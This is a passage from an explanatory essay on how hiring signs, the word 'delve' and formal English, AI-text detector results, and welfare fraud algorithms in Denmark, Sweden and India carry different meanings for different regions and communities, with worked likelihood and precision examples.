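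A program trained on Chinese interviews might take a satirical answer as a sign that the applicant wasn't serious. This is only a possibility, because the answers came from online question-and-answer sites, where people can joke without hurting their chances of being hired.

### Career gaps

The most detailed evidence on a hiring sign whose meaning varies between places concerns unemployment. Sacchi and Samuel (2024), in *Variation in unemployment scarring across labor markets*, surveyed 2,088 recruiters in Bulgaria, Greece, Norway and Switzerland in 2016. Each recruiter was filling a real vacancy in mechanics, finance, health care, catering or information technology, and rated invented résumés for it from 0 to 10. Some résumés included 10 or 20 months of unemployment, which the researchers varied independently of education, experience and sex.

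Recruiters penalized unemployment more in occupations where it was rare. Where the unemployment rate was lowest, at about 2%, fully qualified applicants lost 1.4 points for a spell without work, about half a standard deviation. Where the rate was above 5.8%, the penalty was less than 0.23 points and not statistically significant. Applicants who lacked some required skills faced no clear penalty in any occupation, probably because recruiters had already ruled them out.

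Sacchi and Samuel's explanation is that recruiters blame the applicant when jobs are plentiful and blame the economy when they are scarce. To see why this can be reasonable, suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers are unreliable and that half of them have a gap in their résumé. Among the 900 reliable workers, 2% have a gap where unemployment is low and 20% where it is high.

| | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
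|---|---|---|
| Unreliable workers with a gap | 50 | 50 |
| Reliable workers with a gap | 18 | 180 |
| Precision of a gap as a sign of unreliability | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood ratio | 25 | 2.5 |

An employment gap is a weaker sign in Greece because layoffs there also affect good workers. But the survey measured only what recruiters believed, and nobody checked whether applicants with gaps were less reliable in Norway than in Greece.

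Sacchi and Samuel also tested the opposite idea, that employers who struggle to fill a vacancy become more forgiving of unemployment. They found that recruiters who described their vacancy as very difficult to fill penalized unemployment as much as other recruiters did.

Experiments with actual vacancies in other countries had similar results. Ghent University's *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of nearly 67,000 fictitious applications in seven countries, which also found a larger penalty for gaps in employment where workers were scarce. Up to six months without work did not hurt applicants' chances, and a significant penalty appeared only after about a year.

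None of this research tested a hiring program, but one that learned from the decisions of Swiss health care recruiters, whose field had 2.6% unemployment, would penalize career gaps. The same program, used by a Greek garage, would also penalize mechanics with gaps, although their field had 22.5% unemployment and its recruiters mostly ignored gaps.

Adjusting the program for each country might not be enough. When Sacchi and Samuel replaced the unemployment rates with the names of the four countries, they found no significant differences in the penalty. Occupation mattered too. Bulgaria had 3.4% unemployment in information technology and 7.7% in mechanics, so the estimates imply that a gap would count against a programmer there but hardly against a mechanic.

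## Formal English taken as a sign of AI writing

Schools and publishers use software to check for signs of AI writing, and many readers look for them too. One supposed sign is formal wording, which is normal among educated writers in some countries, including Nigeria.

### The dispute over "delve"

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that a stranger's email proposing a project contained the word "delve", which he called a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. According to Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT*, Nigerians replied that the word is common in their country, especially in speeches at formal gatherings. The author Elnathan John objected that colonial rule had forced English on people who were now being told that nobody used such words in real life.

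Graham then changed his argument and said that formal language in emails is usually a mistake. That is a judgment about style and isn't evidence that ChatGPT wrote the email.

The first claim accuses the writer of deceit, because someone who signs an email presents it as their own work. Graham, quoted in Willison (2026), said that reading an AI-written email with a human signature "feels like being lied to" and that such authors are "trying to trick me".

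Writers accused of using AI can rarely disprove it directly. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that AI detectors provide no evidence comparable to the copied source a plagiarism checker can show. The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) describes a student who had to show an instructor drafts and highlighted readings after Turnitin's detector flagged a paper. Others change how they write. A Nigerian woman told BusinessDay that she had "to water down the writing" in her thesis because a detector kept flagging it.

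### Did Nigerian annotators shape the models' style?

*How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024) summarizes a theory that links the Nigerians' English to ChatGPT's. According to this theory, AI companies hire annotators in countries such as Nigeria to compare a model's answers and vote for the best, so the model may learn to prefer their English. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) quotes an essay that mentions another route, through the Nigerian English in the internet text that models are trained on.

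Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of the first route in two of Meta's models. A base model learns from a large body of text. *Post-training*, which includes the annotators' votes, then turns it into an assistant. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In March 2024, the annotation company Scale AI closed its platform to Nigerian workers. If Meta used that platform, which Chooi considers highly likely, Nigerians could have influenced Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1.

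Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models respond to the same prompts and counted every pair of adjacent words in their answers. He then compared these counts with counts from collections of Nigerian and US writing, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions of word pairs, P and Q, with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

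The distance is 0 if each pair is equally frequent in both collections and 1 if they have no pair in common.

| | Distance from US English | Distance from Nigerian English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

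The difference grew for Llama 2 and shrank for Llama 3.1, as the theory predicts. But post-training moved both models away from both Nigerian and US English, with Llama 2 moving less far from Nigerian English, and the shifts were tiny. Even the base models were closer to Nigerian than to US English, which is odd because they learned mostly from American text. This suggests that the two collections differ in more than nationality.

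Contractions fit the theory better. Post-trained Llama 2 favored pairs such as "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1 favored "it's". The uncontracted pairs are also more common in the Nigerian collection. Chooi argues that if post-training always made models more formal, both models would have avoided contractions.

The counts for "delve" and related forms, such as "delved", do not settle the matter:

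| | Word pairs with "delve" | All word pairs | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 4 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

"Delve" was about four times as common in the Nigerian collection as in the American one. However, a word in running text normally belongs to two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the five Nigerian pairs may come from only three uses. Llama 3.1 also used "delve" more than Llama 2 did, although the Nigerian annotators were probably no longer involved. Llama 3.1's increase over its base model was smaller than Llama 2's (sixfold against eightfold), but those ratios are based on counts of only 2 and 1 for the base models.

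Chooi therefore draws no causal conclusion about "delve". He is also cautious about the wider result, because the Nigerian and US collections may cover different kinds of writing and Meta may have changed other parts of post-training between the two models. A cleaner experiment would train identical base models in the same way, varying only the annotators' country.

### How training changes what a style indicates

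A model's training can change what a person's style indicates even if that person writes exactly as before. The likelihood ratio for "delve" is

P("delve" | AI text) / P("delve" | human text from the region)

How often people use "delve" depends on their region, and how often an AI model uses it depends on how a company trained the model. Llama 2 uses the word about 10 times as often as US writers and about 2.5 times as often as Nigerian ones. Suppose that AI wrote one in five of the emails an investor receives. At Llama 2's rate, an email with "delve" would have a 71% chance of being AI-written if the human senders were American, but only 38% if they were Nigerian.

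The percentages are rough because the counts are small and come from Llama, not ChatGPT. If a model used "delve" more often, both ratios would be higher, but one would still be four times the other. By these figures, the word is still a sign of AI writing in Nigeria, but a weaker one. Graham's inference was reasonable for American senders, though far from certain. However, he applied it to an email from a stranger.

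If annotators do pass their style on to models, their own communities have the most to lose. As a model's English becomes more like theirs, people in those communities are less able to use style to tell human from AI text, and readers elsewhere may increasingly mistake their writing for a machine's. Chooi warns that detectors could also wrongly flag people in these communities more often, though he did not test a detector. These risks would be the same if the resemblance had some other cause.

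The signs also change as companies release new models. By May 2026, Graham was describing the giveaway as a "hard-hitting journalistic style", which he said no founder had used before.

### How detectors use predictable wording

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and *perplexity* summarizes those probabilities for a text of N words:

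perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(word | earlier words))

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity because a language model usually picks likely words. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", the variation in the length and structure of sentences. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text.

Low perplexity, which means predictable wording, is a different sign of AI writing from the word "delve". People who are still learning English may write predictably because they know fewer words, whereas the Nigerians who defended "delve" were defending a large vocabulary. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) argues that academic prose in a second language has recurring features that make it predictable, but other formal styles may not share those features. Evidence about learners therefore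 does not show how detectors treat writing by educated Nigerians.

The best-known evidence about learners comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning a language model could predict their wording more easily.

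When the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 12%, even though the essays now contained ChatGPT's wording. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%, but those flags were no longer clearly mistakes because ChatGPT had rewritten the text.

The samples were small, the two groups differed in age and task, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin replied that its false-positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

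### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

Comparing learners with native speakers doesn't show whether their language or something else about them caused a difference in detector results. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same text. The researchers ran 13 public detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after a native speaker edited each one. The editing company Wordvice supplied the manuscripts and employs one of the researchers.

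The table shows the percentage of texts that six of the detectors flagged. The manuscripts are those from 2018 to 2022, so ChatGPT could have influenced almost none of them. The last column comes from RAID, a large public benchmark, as reproduced in *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025).

| | Original manuscripts | Edited manuscripts | Human texts in RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
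| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 | 6.6 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 | 3.5 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 | 23.2 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 | not tested |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The 13 detectors flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the original manuscripts. Much of that range comes from the choice of cutoff. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For one simple detector based on average word probability, that meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. The average manuscript's score corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 21, so this detector flagged nearly all of them.

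The figures for RoBERTa and RADAR need checking. At the same nominal cutoff, these two detectors flagged few human texts in RAID but most of the manuscripts, while the rates for GLTR, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars hardly differ between the two studies. RoBERTa and RADAR may be more likely than the others to misclassify academic prose by non-native speakers, or their scores may have been read the wrong way around in one of the studies.

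The same edits to manuscripts made Fast-DetectGPT flag more of them and MAGE flag fewer. A second set of percentages in the study, covering the same years, differs somewhat but shows the same directions for both detectors. Heavier editing generally went with larger shifts in score. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 among the least edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 among the most edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts.

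A more native style therefore counts as evidence of AI for one detector and of a human author for another. This makes it hard to say that detectors as a group are biased against non-native writers, or to advise those writers on how to avoid suspicion. The study also included no AI-written texts, so it doesn't show whether Binoculars can recognize human writing or just rarely flags anything.

### Singlish text messages and essays by Asian students

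Few studies have tested detectors on regional varieties of English. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, included Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The table shows the percentage of human-written texts that four open detectors recognized as human:

| | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 26 | 35 | 25 | 98 |
| African American English | 20 | 71 | 52 | 98 |
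| Standard American English | 35 | 97 | 72 | 99 |

Two of the four detectors recognized Singlish as human writing much less often than standard American English, and Desklib did so somewhat less often. ZipPy's results were almost equal across the three groups, but only because it labeled nearly everything human, including almost all the AI-written messages. The Singlish came from a collection of text messages and the American English from a different source, so length and topic may explain part of the gap. Text messages are also very different from formal Nigerian prose.

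The same study included longer essays by American school students. Desklib correctly classified 77% of the English learners' essays and 85% of the other students' essays as human-written, a much smaller gap than the one from 2023.

Li and Wan's own experiment seems to reverse the 2023 result. They took essays by 2,569 people, only 73 of them native speakers, from a collection focused on Asian learners of English, and had 12 language models imitate each writer. After statistical adjustment, the detector Binoculars was 95% accurate for people who learned English as a foreign language and 90% accurate for native speakers. But there were 12 AI essays for every human one, so this accuracy mainly measures how well the detector caught imitations of each group. A detector could score higher for learners and still falsely flag more of their own essays as AI.

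Tests in other regions can be very small. In *False Positives in AI Writing Detection*, Bendo (2026) ran ten essays by Filipino students through the detectors ZeroGPT and Copyleaks.

### Current commercial detectors

Newer commercial detectors do much better on text that people wrote without help. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false-positive rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither flagged any of 200 human texts from RAID, though a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that size.

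These results make the 61% from 2023 a poor guide to how well a good detector works today, but they don't guarantee the same performance everywhere. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open version of Pangram, with a cutoff that produced 1% false positives on benchmark texts. On web pages used as human controls, the false positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. Some of those pages may have contained machine-written text, which would make the true rates lower.

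False positives also depend on how a school reads the detector's output. GPTZero can label an essay "mixed" and mark its verdict as low-confidence. In the admissions study, treating mixed and low-confidence verdicts as proof of AI use raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

Many people also ask AI to correct the English in text they wrote themselves. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of research abstracts after light AI edits and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Yet more than 96% of AI rewrites that had gone through a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI text, got past both detectors. A student who asks AI for help with grammar may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats with AI and disguises the text.

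AI detectors can flag AI-polished text regardless of who wrote it and still burden non-native writers more. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a study of letters to a dermatology journal from the United States and three Asian countries. Detectors flagged 75–85% of the letters after AI polishing, regardless of the writers' language background. But people writing in a second language have more reason to use AI polishing. Whether a flag is an error depends on the local rule, since one university may forbid AI editing and another may allow it.

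It would be easy to test detectors directly on unassisted Nigerian writing. Chooi recommends trying detectors on different varieties of English, and the Nigerian collection he used dates from 2014, so any text a detector flagged would be a false positive. The collection's 400,000 words would make about 1,000 400-word samples. The open version of Pangram would flag about 45 of them if it flagged them at the same rate as English-only web pages, and about 285 at its rate for bilingual pages.

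## Household, foreign ties and shared phones as signs of fraud

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, has a program that flags people for unusual living arrangements. The agency wants to know whether someone who claims benefits as a single person secretly lives with a partner, and whether a pensioner has moved abroad without reporting it. It has no direct record of either, so it looks for signs in data on addresses, homes, incomes and travel.

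Here, the same sign can mean different things in different communities within one country. The agency applies a norm based largely on majority-Danish households to migrant families and disabled people, whose households may differ for innocent reasons.

### How a household becomes suspicious

In 2021 the agency paid about 241 billion kroner (€32 billion) to 2.4 million people. By 2019 it was using up to 60 algorithms, mainly to detect fraud. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines four of them, using interviews and redacted documents. The algorithms put people on a "wonderlist" of questionable cases, and investigators decide which ones to open.

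One of the four, "Really Single", checks people who receive the extra pension or child allowance for single people. Its inputs include income, previous cohabitation, time spent in the area and the size of the home. The agency redacted how it calculates them, but a chart shows that the housing inputs have a lot of influence. A person can stand out by living alone in a large home or by sharing a small one with many others. Officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. The model also looks for incomes so low that the agency doubts anyone could live on them alone.

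"Really Single" is an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers. It divides the data at random again and again until each case stands alone, which takes fewer divisions for unusual cases. In the standard version, a case x among n cases gets the score

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average number of divisions it takes to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for an ordinary case. Ordinary cases score about 0.5 and extreme outliers close to 1.

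This formula does not include fraud. The score measures how rare a combination of features is, which depends on P(X), and the agency assumes that rare households are more often dishonest. An outlier detector doesn't need past examples in which the sign and the harm occurred together, as an ordinary classifier does, so a change in P(X) alone (a pure covariate shift) changes whom it flags. In a city where most old people live with their children, the same program might flag a pensioner who lives alone.

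Multigenerational homes are rare among majority Danes and common in some migrant communities. Amnesty cites a 2022 study by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, which found that 3% of majority-Danish elderly people lived in extended families, compared with 14% of Arab elderly people, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. A program that flagged every such home would flag elderly people from Pakistan almost 14 times as often as elderly majority Danes, even if both groups were equally honest.

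The real gap could be much smaller, because "Really Single" combines many inputs and covers only people who claim as singles. Amnesty could not measure the gap because the agency refused a joint audit, said it held no demographic data, and said it continually overwrites its records of high-risk cases. The multigenerational home is a plausible cause of false alarms, but nobody has shown how many it causes. GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation by Amnesty's team, adds families with more than two children to those at risk.

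### Two addresses and one marriage

Disability can also make a married couple look separated. A pensioner whose wife lived in a nursing home told Amnesty that his municipality had written to say that the couple, married for 46 years, should register as separated because they had different addresses. He had to sign a statement that they were still married and did not intend to divorce. Separate addresses often mean that a marriage has ended, but this couple lived apart because one of them needed care. Amnesty doesn't establish that an algorithm had selected him, so the case illustrates the mistaken inference but isn't evidence of an error by "Really Single".

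Other people have had to prove that they don't share a household. The Dane Age Association, which represents older people, had heard of pensioners who were investigated because they spent a lot of time with somebody who lived elsewhere. They might try to use their electricity or water use to prove that they lived alone. A former head of a citizens' service described a divorced couple who had flats in the same building, ate together twice a week and shared an old car to drive their three children around. His staff had investigated them as a possible common household, but he concluded that they led separate lives.

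Part of the difficulty is that the agency has no firm definition of cohabiting. Its guidelines describe it as sharing a household, and the practical and financial advantages of doing so, with somebody one could legally marry. But they also set "no fixed boundaries" and allow two people to count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. Two caseworkers could therefore agree on every fact about a household and still disagree about whether the people in it are cohabiting. As with the food stamp rules mentioned earlier, more data about the household would not resolve the disagreement.

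### Ties to another country

The agency uses "Model Abroad" to find people who have left Denmark but still receive a Danish pension. The model estimates how strong each person's ties to other countries are, using citizenship, travel, property, bank accounts and other records. The agency then concentrates on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus three neighboring countries. This focus is partly due to a lack of information, because Denmark has agreements with the EEA countries that make residence there easier to check.

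Foreign ties are reasonable evidence that a person could live abroad, but weaker evidence that they do. For a pensioner with grandchildren in Turkey, long visits and a Turkish bank account may be a normal part of family life. Both would be more surprising for a pensioner with no family there.

An official told Amnesty that foreign citizens have a larger incentive to leave when they retire because they have family to go home to. The official added that the rate for Danes was "a little bit lower". Such a small difference would justify only slightly more suspicion of foreigners.

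In its reply, the agency said that ties to Denmark weigh more than ties abroad. The model selects people only if their ties to Denmark are weak or absent and their ties to another country are at least medium. Citizenship has a low weight and can never produce more than a weak tie by itself. This rebuts the charge that the model selects people for their passport alone, but not Amnesty's objection that citizenship should have no weight at all because it can reveal ethnic origin. Amnesty also argues that the agency could check tax residence instead, which would be simpler and less intrusive.

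### What the 90% figure means

The agency gave Amnesty these figures for 2023. The last column divides the third by the second:

| | Cases passed to investigators | Cases opened | Benefits stopped or reduced | Share of opened cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Really Single" | 412 | 292 | 135 | 46% |
| "Model Abroad" | 511 | 351 | 36 | 10% |
| Parental leave checks | 491 | 207 | 72 | 35% |

Amnesty concluded that almost 90% of the cases opened through "Model Abroad" led to no further action. The news agency AFP, in Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024), reported that these cases turned out not to be fraudulent. This slightly overstates the finding, because a case can also end without a change in payments when investigators can't prove anything. The remaining 10% or so were not all fraud either, because the welfare agency also counts honest errors.

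The agency also warned against dividing one column by another. Investigators may open a case in 2023 and finish it in 2024, so the 36 successes did not necessarily come from the 351 cases. This makes little difference if the number of cases is steady from year to year, but if "Model Abroad" was expanding in 2023, its true success rate would be higher than the 10% obtained by dividing 36 by 351.

With those reservations, about nine investigations left a payment unchanged for every one that changed it. The formula used earlier for banning a word also applies here. At 10% precision, investigating is justified only if finding one wrong payment is worth about nine times the harm of investigating an innocent person.

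This figure alone isn't enough to tell whether foreign ties are a useless sign, because that depends on what investigators would have found without the model. If 1% of all pensioners had secretly moved abroad, random checks would succeed 1% of the time and "Model Abroad" would be ten times better. If 10% had moved, the model would be no better than chance. Two national estimates of fraud don't settle this, because they measure shares of money across many benefits, not shares of pensioners who have left the country. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark's Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), the IT company KMD once estimated that up to 5% of Danish welfare payments were fraudulent, an estimate some academics criticized, while an estimate for France was 0.39%.

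In 2022, the agency's data-mining unit as a whole selected nearly 50,000 cases, and about 4,000 of them, or 8%, led to some form of punishment. "Model Abroad" doesn't look unusually bad against that rough benchmark, though the years and outcomes differ. In 2023, 7% of the cases it passed to investigators led to a change in payments. "Really Single" did much better, at 33%, perhaps because hidden partners are more common or easier to prove than hidden departures.

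Even a good benchmark for the whole model wouldn't show whether foreign ties mean something different for migrants. Testing this would require separate success rates for migrants and other Danes with similar records, which the agency has not published.

### A random sample in Sweden

Sweden has a randomly selected comparison group, which Denmark lacks. Its Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to check parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyzes 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group makes mistakes when no model decides whom to check.

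| | Selected | Wrongly flagged, among people without mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign background compared with Swedish | 2.5 times as often | 2.4 times as often | 1.20 times as high |
| Women compared with men | 1.5 times as often | 1.7 times as often | 0.93 times as high |
| No degree compared with a degree | 3.3 times as often | 3 times as often | 1.19 times as high |

The first row looks contradictory. People of foreign background who had made no mistakes were much more likely to come under investigation, yet the model was right about foreigners more often than about Swedes. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that each group has 10,000 parents and that 2,000 in each have made a mistake:

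| | Foreign background | Swedish background |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 100 |
| Flagged with a mistake | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged without a mistake | 160 | 70 |
| Precision | 36% | 30% |
| Share of the 8,000 without mistakes who are flagged | 2.0% | 0.9% |

A defender of this model could cite the precision to argue that it should flag even more people of foreign background, while a critic could cite the last row, where innocent people in that group face more than twice the risk. Further measurement would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the agency owes people who have done nothing wrong.

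The real data therefore give no sign that the model's flags were less reliable for people of foreign background. The evidence against the model is stronger for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model selected them more often and was slightly less precise for them. Something the model used as a sign of mistakes apparently indicated little more than being a woman. Nobody outside the agency can tell what it was, because the agency kept the inputs secret.

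These figures concern mistakes, which need not be fraud. To estimate fraud, the Swedish agency treated any application with at least two wrongly paid days as intentional, without investigating intent. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraudulent. A threshold of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6%, with no change in the parents' behavior.

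Few suspicions of fraud led to a conviction. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this allowance and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

The agency designed its own fairness test, which the 2017 model would have passed. In the first step, a group fails if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men for investigation and still pass. With the 2017 model, only people with higher education failed the first step, because it selected so few of them, and they passed the second.

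Denmark's agency told Amnesty that it tries to find roughly the same share of true fraud cases in every demographic group. It is unclear how the agency could check this without demographic data, or without knowing about fraud among people it never investigated. Even if it found the same share in every group, it could still be investigating many more innocent people in some groups than in others.

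### Phones, postcodes and motorbikes in India

Signs of fraud and poverty can also mean different things in two districts or for two people in one family. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalized Indian communities. The interviews describe how systems can go wrong but do not measure how often.

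Many apps in India identify people by their phone number. But women often borrow phones, and many people own several SIM cards or change their number frequently, so one number can represent several people, and one person can appear to be several users. The interviewees described this only as a failure to identify users, but it could easily become a reason to accuse them. For example, a lender that treats several applications from one phone as a sign of invented borrowers would flag a family that shares a phone.

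According to one interviewee, a model built around family units may treat the Hijra as fraudulent or overlook them altogether. The Hijra are a marginalized community of intersex and transgender people, and members may live together in one housing unit. The problem is similar to the Danish one with multigenerational homes, but the interviewee did not name a particular system.

A postcode is often a weaker sign of income in India than in the West. Segregation has left many Western postcodes fairly uniform, so an address there gives some indication of a resident's income or ethnicity. In many Indian postcodes, slums stand next to expensive houses, so a lender that judged applicants by postcode would often fail to tell rich applicants from poor ones.

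Lending apps in India also use phone records to assess people who have no credit history. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, popular apps counted daily calls to parents, more than 58 stored contacts and car-racing games as signs of a good borrower. Many interviewees thought the designers had imagined the user as a middle-class man. If a woman applies for a loan on her brother's phone, the app assesses her using his contacts and games.

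Repayment records can also be misleading. One researcher found women who borrowed and repaid in the names of male relatives because they expected the scoring to be biased against women. Their repayments were recorded accurately but credited to men, so a lender that retrained its model on these records would be treating the women's repayments as evidence that men are reliable.

Another interviewee gave the simplest example of a sign that depends on place: a motorbike is a nuisance to its owner in Mumbai but a mark of great wealth in a village. Suppose that an aid program uses motorbikes to identify households that don't need help, and that half the households in each place are poor. These numbers are invented:

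| | Village | Mumbai | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off households with a motorbike | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Poor households with a motorbike | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1 | 2.25 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of households in the two places. A national model that ignored location would learn a ratio of 2.25, which is too low for the village and too high for Mumbai. It would then count a motorbike against a poor courier in Mumbai who needs one for work, even though owning a motorbike there is unrelated to wealth. A separate model for every country would not prevent this error, just as country names did not explain the penalty for career gaps.

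Using a scoring model outside the country it was trained in could add to these problems. If most adults in the training country have their own phone, the model would treat a shared phone as one person with an unusually large number of contacts. Whether that helps or hurts the person would depend on the model as well as the country. A credit score that rewards contacts would rate an applicant who shares a phone higher, while an outlier detector like Denmark's would treat the sharing as suspicious.

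### The case for risk scoring

Annika Jacobsen, the head of the Danish data-mining unit, said in the Pulitzer Center's article that her algorithms only flag people. A person examines each case, and claimants can appeal. She argued that preventing fraud and error maintains trust in the welfare state, and that earlier checks would spare people from repaying large sums.

The unit recovered €23.1 million from its 2022 cases on an annual budget of €3.1 million. That is a good return, though the budget may not include municipal investigators' time, and it leaves out the harm to people who were investigated when they had done nothing wrong. The return also doesn't show how much the same investigators would have recovered from other leads. The €23.1 million is less than 0.1% of what the agency pays out in a year.

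Jacobsen considers algorithms fairer than the alternatives. She said that anonymous tips are unreliable and made up 14% of the cases local officials chose to investigate in 2017, while 26% came from her unit. These percentages show where the cases came from, but not which source was more accurate. Her general point is still reasonable, because neighbors who report each other also treat unusual households and foreign habits as signs of fraud, and nobody can audit their judgments.

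She also objects to random checks because they burden people who aren't under suspicion. That burden is real, but without Sweden's 1,047 random cases, no one could have compared its model with chance. A country that does no random checks spares some innocent people but loses its best way to find out whether its model is unfair to others.

Local investigators were less enthusiastic. Morten Bruun Jonassen, the head of Copenhagen's control team, said that only a "very small" number of the cases he encountered involved fraud. Machine-flagged cases made up 13% of his team's work, and he started more investigations from school and social worker tips than from machine flags. An official from the same team told Amnesty that the models seemed to come from people who had never worked with cases. Municipalities across Denmark, though, rated their satisfaction with the data-mining unit between 4 and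 5 out of 7 on average.

Human review protects people from losing money because of a score, but the investigation can still be distressing. Copenhagen's standard letter tells people they were selected through a "register coordination" and invites them to send a lease or bank statements. Recipients often phone to ask what the term means. The letter doesn't mention an algorithm, so recipients can't challenge the sign that made them look suspicious.

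### Suspension in Sweden and calls for a ban

Sweden's agency has stopped using its model. The country's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, after the findings by Lighthouse Reports, and closed it in November because the agency was no longer using the model. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It had previously maintained that the model fully complied with Swedish law. The agency has no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on their workers' absences.

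The Dutch government fell in 2021 because officials had wrongly accused about 20,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, sometimes over errors as small as a missing signature. An algorithm had selected thousands of parents for investigation, nearly 70% of them first- or second-generation migrants. The data protection authority found that the algorithm's use of nationality was illegal. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

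Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which compares nine countries including Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, goes further and calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in social security, migration and law enforcement. Amnesty argues that better data cannot remove the bias, because the data reflect past inequality and officials decide what counts as a risk. Sweden's two-day threshold for fraud is a good example of such a decision. Amnesty also found very little published evidence that these systems work, which is a fair criticism of agencies that keep their results secret. However, a lack of evidence doesn't show that every model fails, and "Really Single" led to a change in payments in nearly half the cases opened.

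The proposed ban covers risk profiling, which Amnesty defines as selecting people mainly because they resemble past offenders, not because of something they did that concretely indicates fraud. That would include flagging someone for living in a crowded flat. If Sweden's agency instead compares a parent's claim with the employer's record for the same day, it will be checking the parent's own conduct, in this case whether they were at work.

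## Phone use and social contacts as signs of militancy in Gaza

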